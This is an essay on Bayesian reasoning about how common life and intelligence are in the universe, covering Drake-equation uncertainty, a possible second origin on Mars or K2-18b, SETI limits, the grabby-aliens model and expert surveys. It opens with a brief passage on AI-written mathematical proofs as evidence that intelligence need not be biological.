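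This route has recently led as far as AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. Anthropic and then OpenAI released the proofs on 23 November 2026. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is found by choosing one number from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same except that half of the products are subtracted.

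This small difference greatly changes how much arithmetic is needed. For the determinant, the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a power of the table's size, n. For the permanent, the new proofs show that this number grows faster than any power of n, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A computer has checked versions of both proofs. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), ranks the result as the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

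In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of another famous conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof is good evidence that the models do more than rearrange what people have written. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

These results show that a system without living parts can do original research-level mathematics. Anyone who thinks intelligence needs biology must either deny that such work takes intelligence or define intelligence as something other than performance, such as consciousness.

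The 2012 argument reasoned from evolution to AI, but AI also provides some evidence about evolution. Hard Intelligence implies that workable algorithms for intelligence are rare, yet engineers have found one within decades. We would exist even if they had failed, so the selection effect that hid the difficulty of our own evolution does not apply in the same way. Suppose engineers had a 50% chance of succeeding by now if such algorithms are plentiful and a 5% chance if they are rare. Their success then favours plentiful algorithms by a factor of 10. But learning from the writing of intelligent beings may be much easier than finding intelligence from scratch. If that raised the 5% to 25%, the factor would be only 2. Even if such algorithms are plentiful, we still would not know how often evolution produces animals with brains that can run them.

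AI is not a second independent origin of intelligence, because humans built it and trained it on their own writing. Life that arose independently on Mars would have had to overcome the same obstacles as life on Earth, but AI started from a species that had already overcome them. AI is therefore no evidence about how often life begins, and bears mainly on the last step, from intelligent species to post-biological intelligence.

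Laplace's rule is more appropriate for that link than it was for life. If we treat humanity as one technological species chosen at random and start with a uniform prior for the fraction that build capable AI, one success gives an expected fraction of 2/3. Both the uniform prior and the random draw are still assumptions. The 2/3 also covers only whether a species builds such systems, not whether they would last without their builders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. This makes an independent lineage of machines easier to imagine, but people began the lineage and still maintain the industry it depends on.

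### Why uncertainty covers so many powers of ten

For the origin of life, nobody can yet point to a working process, but chemistry can still help to shape the prior. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, start from Spiegel and Turner's formula, but measure λ, the rate of origins, per unit of volume as well as time. If V is the volume of suitable material on a planet, the chance that life begins in the available time t is:

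1 − exp(−λVt)

The time could be from 10 million to 10 billion years, a range of three orders of magnitude. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, because life might have been able to start throughout an ocean or only in thin films near volcanic heat. The rate is far more uncertain than either.

Suppose that life requires one particular chain of L units, that there are four kinds of unit, and that chains form at random. The chance that a chain of that length is the right one is 1/4^L.

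| Length of chain | Chance that a random chain is right |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 10^12 |
| 40 | 1 in 10^24 |
| 80 | 1 in 10^48 |
| 160 | 1 in 10^96 |

Knowing the length only to within a factor of eight therefore leaves the chance uncertain by 84 orders of magnitude. In real chemistry the chance is higher, since many chains might work and some may form more easily than others. But nobody knows how many would work, and that number could vary enormously.

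Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty about the origin of life covers at least 200 orders of magnitude. They represent it with a log-normal distribution (a bell curve over powers of ten) that has a median of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

### A large average and an empty galaxy

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between expecting many civilisations and seeing no sign of them. Sandberg and colleagues attribute it largely to people putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation, as if the guesses were certain.

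Suppose the Galaxy has 10 billion habitable planets besides Earth, and you think it equally likely that civilisations arise on one in 10 million of them or on one in 10^15. The expected number of other civilisations is 1,000 in the first case and 0.00001 in the second, so the average is about 500. But there is roughly a 50% chance that we are alone, because in the second case there is almost certainly nobody else. Someone who treated the average as the known expected number would put the chance of being alone at exp(−500), or about one in 10^217.

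The paper's example has nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying their averages gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilisation, or 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. If that figure were certain, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10^44. When all nine factors vary independently, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but 21% of galaxies are empty. A few low factors are enough to make the product tiny, and a small number of very crowded galaxies keep the average up.

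Sandberg and colleagues then applied this method to the Drake equation in two ways. First, they drew each factor at random from published estimates, mixing optimistic and pessimistic figures. Second, they used their own ranges, including the very wide one for the origin of life.

| Source of the ranges | Average number in the Galaxy | Median | Chance we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
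|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

Our failure to detect other civilisations then raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what we think we would have noticed. The lack of signals from nearby stars barely raises it, but the absence of any settlement of the Galaxy raises it a great deal. Nearly all of the change falls on the most uncertain factor, the fraction of planets with life. In the strongest case, the median for that fraction falls by a factor of about 10^37, while the median lifetime of civilisations hardly changes, so not finding other civilisations is only weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves.

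These calculations don't count our own existence as evidence. In the example with two possible rates, SIA would multiply the odds on the higher rate by 100 million, and the chance of being alone would fall almost to zero before we took the silence into account. Under SSA, we could keep the 50%, as long as the universe is large enough to have observers at either rate.

### The lower limit is also a guess

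One objection is that the wide prior produces the result, and its standard deviation of 50 is also a guess. If some process made life far more likely to start than a random search would, the lowest rates may not deserve any probability. Proteins, for example, fold without a hopelessly long random search. Sandberg and colleagues reply that this ability is a product of evolution, and that a similar shortcut before evolution began would be speculative.

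Suppose that 10 billion planets are available and every later step is certain. We would then probably be alone only if the rate of origins were below 10^-10 per planet. The table gives the probability that the rate is that low for bell curves of different widths. In the last column, the median is 10 billion times higher.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Median of 1 origin per planet | Median of 10^10 origins per planet |
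|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 34% |
| 20 | 31% | 16% |
| 10 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.003% |

Sandberg and colleagues say that even such a large shift in the median has only a minor effect. This holds for the width they chose, but with a standard deviation of 10 the same shift lowers the probability from 16% to 2%. Their conclusion therefore depends much more on the width of the curve than on its centre.

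Wider priors can be worse. The physicist Max Tegmark used a log-uniform prior with no upper limit for the distance between civilisations. Only six orders of magnitude separate the radius of the Galaxy from that of the observable universe, and infinitely many lie beyond, so he concluded that we are probably alone in the observable universe. This prior makes that conclusion almost inevitable once we know that the Galaxy has nobody else.

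*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* proposes a prior that is less sensitive to its limits than a log-uniform prior. In a simplified version, the chance per site is 10^-x, and each doubling of x gets equal probability. If x runs from 1 to 100, this gives a 67% probability that the chance is above 10^-22, compared with 21% for a log-uniform prior over the same range. If x runs to 10,000, the figures are 34% and 0.2%. The lower limit on the chance still matters, and choosing this prior over a log-uniform one is also a judgement.

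Sandberg and colleagues have a good reply to the general objection. A single best guess is also a prior, with all its probability on one value, and it is harder to defend than a wide range. They claim only that an empty galaxy should not surprise us, which doesn't require the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy to be exactly 52%. Even when they set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic published value, that chance was 41%.

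The reply is effective against anyone confident that the Galaxy has other civilisations, since that confidence requires putting nearly all the probability on fairly high rates. The 52% is still not a measurement, and the reply does not support confidence that we are alone. To exclude rates below 10^-10 on physical grounds, chemists would have to describe a way for life to begin in enough detail to calculate how often it works.

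## What further evidence would be worth

Nobody knows when chemists will be able to calculate how often life begins, but observations could also resolve much of the uncertainty. The most valuable observation would be a second example of life, because our existence does not guarantee that anyone would find one.

### A second origin

If astronomers chose a suitable planet at random and found life that had begun there independently, the likelihood of that result would be p, the chance of life per site. The result would favour a p of one in ten over one in a million by a factor of 100,000. Someone who had put the odds against the higher value at a million to one would then put them at ten to one. By comparison, Kipping obtained a factor of 13 from life's early start on Earth.

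Spiegel and Turner found that a hypothetical second origin of life on Mars would raise even a pessimist's estimate of λ, the average number of origins per billion years. This is because the likelihood of a second origin keeps falling as λ gets smaller, unlike the likelihood of Earth's.

The number of planets astronomers examine also matters. Finding life on one planet among 1,000 would suggest a rate of about one in 1,000, even if news reports mentioned only that planet. A confirmed signal from another civilisation would be evidence about life, intelligence and technology, since all three must have arisen there.

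### Life that may have travelled

All this assumes that the second origin really is separate. Impacts knock rocks off Mars and Earth, and some of those rocks might have carried microbes from one planet to the other. If p is the chance that life began separately on Mars and q the chance that it has life because of such a transfer, then the chance that Mars has had life is:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

The table compares common life, with p = 0.5, and rare life, with p = one in a million.

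| Chance of transfer, q | Life on Mars if life is common | Life on Mars if life is rare | Bayes factor for common life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.1% | 500 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 10% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |

Even a one in 1,000 chance that life was transferred between Earth and Mars makes the evidence from Martian life 1,000 times weaker. Biochemistry could restore most of its strength, because Martian organisms with a different genetic code and different amino acids would almost certainly have had a separate origin. But an ancient rock may preserve only minerals and simple organic matter, which might not show whether Martian life was related to ours.

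For this reason, Chen and Kipping leave the solar system's other worlds out of their study of how to measure λ. Life around another star would be much safer evidence of a separate origin, because microbes are far less likely to survive a journey between stars than one between planets.

### Fossils, flasks and telescopes

Chen and Kipping compare three ways of learning about λ: finding earlier evidence of life on Earth, trying to create life in the laboratory, and surveying planets around other stars. They measure how much each would change a log-uniform prior that already takes Earth's early start into account. If Q is the old probability of each possibility and P the new one, the information gained is the sum of:

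P × log(P/Q)

Moving from 50% to 90% confidence in a hypothesis gains 0.53 bits of information. Moving from 90% to 99% gains only 0.10, so people learn little from a result they already expected.

Earlier fossils can only raise the lower limit on λ, and may raise it by a negligible amount. They can't set an upper limit because any sufficiently high rate is consistent with an early start.

Chen and Kipping also imagine a laboratory experiment in which many containers reproduce conditions on an Earth-like planet. If life arose in none of them, very high rates of abiogenesis would be untenable. Within the ranges they tested, this result could provide more information than earlier fossils. They present it as a thought experiment, and scale would be a serious obstacle in practice. Earth's oceans hold about 10^21 litres. If life could begin anywhere in them, the volume multiplied by the time observed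 would be about 10^26 times smaller for 1,000 litres watched for ten years than for the oceans over a billion years. Finding no life would then exclude only rates far above 1,000 per billion years, which Chen and Kipping's prior already excludes.

Chen and Kipping leave a successful origin-of-life experiment out of their comparison because it would teach us so much that including it would be pointless. If chemists could reproducibly create life under realistic conditions, they would have a process whose rate they could try to calculate. No current prior for λ is based on such a process.

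Only the survey of planets could set both an upper and a lower limit on λ. If 30% of planets 5 billion years old had life, λ would be about 0.07 origins per billion years, and larger samples would narrow the range. Finding life on every planet would add little information under the main prior, because with its lower limit of 0.001 that prior already makes life likely on most such planets. With a lower limit of 10^-22, the same result would be much more surprising.

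Finding no life in a small survey would be strong evidence only against very optimistic estimates of how common life is. The proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope, would examine about 25 Earth-like planets. If none had life, the 95% upper limit on p, the probability that such a planet has life, would be 11%. That result would hardly distinguish a p of one in 100 from one in 10^20, but a single confirmed case of life among the 25 would favour the higher value by a factor of nearly 10^18.

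### Two candidates

Nobody has confirmed life beyond Earth, but scientists announced two candidates in 2025. In April, astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope reported that the planet K2-18b may have traces of dimethyl sulfide or dimethyl disulfide, which are associated with living things on Earth. In September, NASA announced a potential sign of ancient life in Cheyava Falls, a rock in Mars's Jezero Crater that a rover had sampled the year before. The rock has "leopard spots", mineral rings of a kind that microbes often produce on Earth.

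In *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues asked astrobiologists about the K2-18b and Cheyava Falls claims, each within two weeks of its announcement. The statement in each survey was that scientists had "probably" found life there, and it drew 496 replies for K2-18b and 424 for Cheyava Falls.

| Response | K2-18b | Cheyava Falls |
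|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Disagree | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |

Vickers and colleagues converted the answers into average probabilities of 28.4% for K2-18b and 40.8% for Cheyava Falls. They counted "neutral" as 50%, which accounts for about half of the Cheyava Falls figure. Leaving out the neutral answers lowers the averages to about 20% and 35% but keeps their order, which matters more than the exact figures.

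ScienceAlert's *We Surveyed Scientists About Aliens. Their Answers Were Revealing* (2026) suggests that the rock may have persuaded more people because scientists could study it directly and in detail. But the candidate that experts find more convincing is also the one that might share an origin with life on Earth. If the chance of transfer were 10%, even certain proof of ancient life on Mars would favour common life by a factor of only 5.5 in the example above. Life on K2-18b, if it exists, would be far better evidence.

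Astronomers have also searched K2-18b for radio signals and found none, according to Space Daily's *The search for alien radio signals from K2-18b* (2026). This result doesn't help settle the dispute over the molecules, since microbes do not transmit radio signals.

### When the false-positive rate is unknown

Something else could have produced the same signs in both candidates. Researchers once proposed phosphine gas as a sign of life with no known false positives on rocky planets. After astronomers reported it on Venus, others suggested several ways it could form without life. In *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, Kipping (2026) asks what a survey could establish if nobody knows how often such signs appear without life.

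Let f be the fraction of planets with a sign of life that living things produced, and C the chance that something else produces the same sign. The chance of a positive result is:

1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

This is the formula for Mars again, with false positives in place of travelling microbes. Swapping f and C changes nothing, so the number of positives cannot show which of the two is high. If both have uniform priors and all N planets test positive, the Bayes factor for life is:

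1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

For 25 planets this is only 3.9. Reaching 10, the usual threshold for strong evidence, would take 12,366 planets, all positive. With two other priors Kipping tried, it would take more than 40 trillion.

Setting a maximum for C helps a great deal. If C cannot exceed 0.9, 14 positives out of 14 are enough. A maximum of 0.99 requires 83, and 0.999 requires 461. Kipping sees no good way to justify one of these limits over another.

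His alternative is to divide the planets into two groups, chosen so that life should be more common in one group than in the other but false positives should be equally common in both. Suppose that 8 of 24 planets test positive. Treated as one group, they give a Bayes factor of 0.44, slightly against life. If they are divided into two groups of 12 and all eight positives are in the same group, the factor is 18 in favour of life, because a shared false-positive rate would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

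A survey of 12 planets in each of two groups has 13 × 13 = 169 possible results, and 40 of them (24%) would be strong evidence for life. With 76 planets in total, at least half of the possible results would be strong evidence. These shares are not a survey's chances of success. If life exists on one planet in a million, for example, a survey of 76 will almost certainly find no life, however its designers divide the sample.

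The groups are hard to choose. Planets that are less suitable for life will usually have different chemistry, and so perhaps a different false-positive rate. Kipping tentatively suggests comparing planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone with planets that have a neighbour there. If life spreads between neighbours, it should be more common in the second group, and there is no obvious reason why false positives would be more common there too. The transfer of life between planets, which weakens the evidence from Mars, would then help astronomers detect life elsewhere. But if life rarely spreads this way, it will be about equally common in both groups and the comparison will fail. Astronomers may also miss some neighbours, or misjudge where the habitable zone ends.

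### The empty sky

Searches for technology have produced many false alarms and no confirmed detection. False alarms do less harm to an upper limit on how common transmitters are, because searchers can count every detection as a possible transmitter, as *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) does.

Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, calculates a limit from a decade of observations with the Green Bank radio telescope. If astronomers examine n stars and find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the fraction with a detectable transmitter is:

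[1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / (eD)

Here e is the share of signals that the software would catch (94%), and D is the share of the time that a transmitter points at us. If transmitters always point at us, the limit is 6.3 per 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years, which still allows up to 630,000 transmitters per 10 billion stars. If they point at us only 1% of the time, the limit is 100 times higher.

The transmitters also have to be powerful for us to detect them. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) could have detected a transmitter of about 10^14 watts 33 light-years away. Our strong surveillance radars have an equivalent power of 10^8 to 10^9 watts, so that survey would have missed them beyond the outer solar system. Astronomers have hardly begun to search at millimetre and submillimetre wavelengths, as Cooper (2026) notes in *Are aliens running out of places to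 hide?*.

Tighter limits need stronger assumptions. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) sets an upper limit of about 10,000 communicative civilisations in the Galaxy by assuming that any such civilisation would have sent a probe here if its star had passed near the Sun.

A failed search also constrains only the number of civilisations detectable at the time of the search, not the number that have ever existed, as *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) points out. If the expected number detectable at that time is η, the chance of finding none is exp(−η), which falls below 5% when η exceeds 3.

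The silence therefore affects some hypotheses much more than others.

| Hypothesis | Effect of finding nothing |
|---|---|
| Many old machine civilisations have spread through the Galaxy and visibly changed it | Strong evidence against |
| One star in 1,000 has a detectable transmitter that always points at us | Practically ruled out within 20,000 light-years |
| Many civilisations have radio and radar like ours | Almost none |
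| Machine civilisations last a long time but stay small or inconspicuous | Almost none |
| Simple life is common | Almost none |

If 1,000 civilisations arose in the Galaxy long ago and each had a 1% chance of spreading visibly across it, we should expect ten such expansions, and the chance of none would be about one in 22,000. Dick's view that most civilisations are post-biological is consistent with our seeing none only if there are few civilisations, few of them expand, or their expansion is hard to see.

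The last possibility is hard to exclude. Machines that captured most of a star's light would give off waste heat in the infrared, and *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) lists three searches for such heat, none of which has a confirmed detection. Ivliev replies that small machines could spread without harvesting energy on that scale, and thinks looking for artefacts, for example in images of the Moon, would be more useful.

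Silence is even easier to reconcile with a Galaxy full of simple life, because microbes don't send signals. *Is A Nearby Advanced Alien Civilization Out There* (Cowing, 2026) describes a study based on the untested assumption that evolution advances with the total amount of photosynthesis on a planet. The study estimates that TRAPPIST-1e, though older than Earth, has had only 21% of Earth's total and may still have nothing beyond microbes.

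### Grabby aliens

A selection effect weakens the evidence from silence too. If an expanding civilisation had taken over Earth a billion years ago, humans would probably not have evolved. We were therefore likely to find our own planet unoccupied, even if most others are occupied.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) builds a model on this idea. Its "grabby" civilisations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent species like ours from arising there. Each lasts until another displaces it. The model has three unknowns: how often such civilisations arise, how fast they expand, and the number of hard steps, n. The chance that a grabby civilisation has arisen in a given region by time t grows as tⁿ.

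Hanson and colleagues want to explain why we are here so early. The hard-steps formula implies that advanced life is much more likely on planets around small, long-lived stars. By their calculation, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless n, the number of hard steps, is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain our early date, because a species that sees an empty sky must evolve before they fill the universe.

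We do not see any expanding civilizations, so in the model they must expand very fast. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, it reaches us a billion years after its first light does, which gives us a long time to notice it. At 90% of the speed of light, the interval is only 110 million years. A fast expansion would overtake most observers soon after they could first see it, so most observers who exist see nothing.

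In the model's best fit, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If they develop from quieter civilisations, these estimates limit how many quiet ones there can be. The Milky Way has as many stars as about 1,000 average galaxies, so if one grabby civilisation arises per 10 million average galaxies, the chance of one arising here is about one in 10,000. To expect even one quiet civilisation here, we would need about 10,000 quiet ones for every grabby one.

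| To expect at least one other quiet civilisation | Chance that a quiet civilisation becomes grabby |
|---|---|
| Ever active anywhere that we could have seen | Below about 1 in 1,000 |
| Ever in our Galaxy | Below about 1 in 10,000 |
| In our Galaxy now | Below about 1 in 10 million |

These figures assume that quiet civilisations last a million years on average. They imply poor prospects for radio searches if even a small fraction of species go on to expand.

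The argument works only if our early date is puzzling. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, or if planets around small stars are unsuitable for complex life, much of the puzzle disappears. Hanson and colleagues answer that the usual doubts about small stars are based on the assumption that life must follow a path like Earth's, and that most of those problems would hardly matter on an ocean world. The puzzle also depends on assuming that we should expect to be typical of all the civilisations that will ever arise, which is close to the reasoning behind the doomsday argument.

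*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that a mostly occupied universe around an empty local region conflicts with the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere. Astronomers could test the idea, it adds, by looking at distant galaxies. Hanson and colleagues propose another test. If grabby civilisations change their regions only subtly, they may be expanding more slowly, and their borders should appear as long circular arcs across the sky. Until someone finds such arcs, the model shows only that an empty sky is compatible with a crowded universe.

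### What expert agreement adds

Most experts think extraterrestrial life is likely, even without any of this evidence. *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, by Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, found in 2024 that 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists thought at least basic life likely to exist elsewhere in the universe, while fewer than 2% disagreed. In further surveys, 67.4% thought complex life likely and 58.2% thought intelligent life likely.

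The question was whether life exists anywhere else, so the answers are a poor guide to how common it is. Vickers points out in *Do aliens exist?* that even someone who thinks life begins on only one habitable world in 10^18 should agree that it exists elsewhere if there are 10^20 such worlds. The 86.6% could therefore include people who think the Galaxy is full of life and people who think it has none beyond Earth.

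The answers are also far from independent. Excluding neutral replies, 451 astrobiologists agreed and ten disagreed. If each had judged independently with a 60% chance of being right, their votes would favour extraterrestrial life by a factor of more than 10^77. That figure is not credible, because the respondents read the same papers and know the same single case. Counting their votes separately is like counting each species on Earth as a separate origin of life.

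Hughes (2026), in *Most experts now believe aliens exist. Here's what convinced them*, gives the experts' usual reasons: Earth is nothing special (the mediocrity principle), there are a vast number of planets (the size of N), and life began here quickly, which favours common life by a factor of perhaps 13. Anyone who has already weighed these arguments would count them twice by adding the survey as further evidence. For someone who has not, the survey is a fair summary of how specialists weigh them, but it cannot make the arguments stronger.

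Vickers and colleagues checked whether astrobiology attracts people who already believe in extraterrestrial life. Among 534 scientists in other fields, 88.4% agreed that life elsewhere is likely, so that probably doesn't explain the consensus. But the check cannot detect a prior that nearly all scientists share. One reviewer thought the evidence behind the consensus was effectively zero. Vickers and colleagues reply that indirect evidence also counts, and conclude that the agreement justifies moderate but not high confidence. That conclusion seems reasonable for the claim that life exists somewhere in so large a universe, but it would not be for the claim that life is common.

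Expert opinion is worth more on Cheyava Falls and K2-18b, where specialists know things about minerals, spectra and instruments that other people do not. Despite their general optimism, few thought that either discovery was probably a sign of life. Vickers and colleagues plan to repeat both surveys in 2028. A large change in opinion by then would be more informative than the present figures, provided it followed new measurements and not just three more years of discussion.
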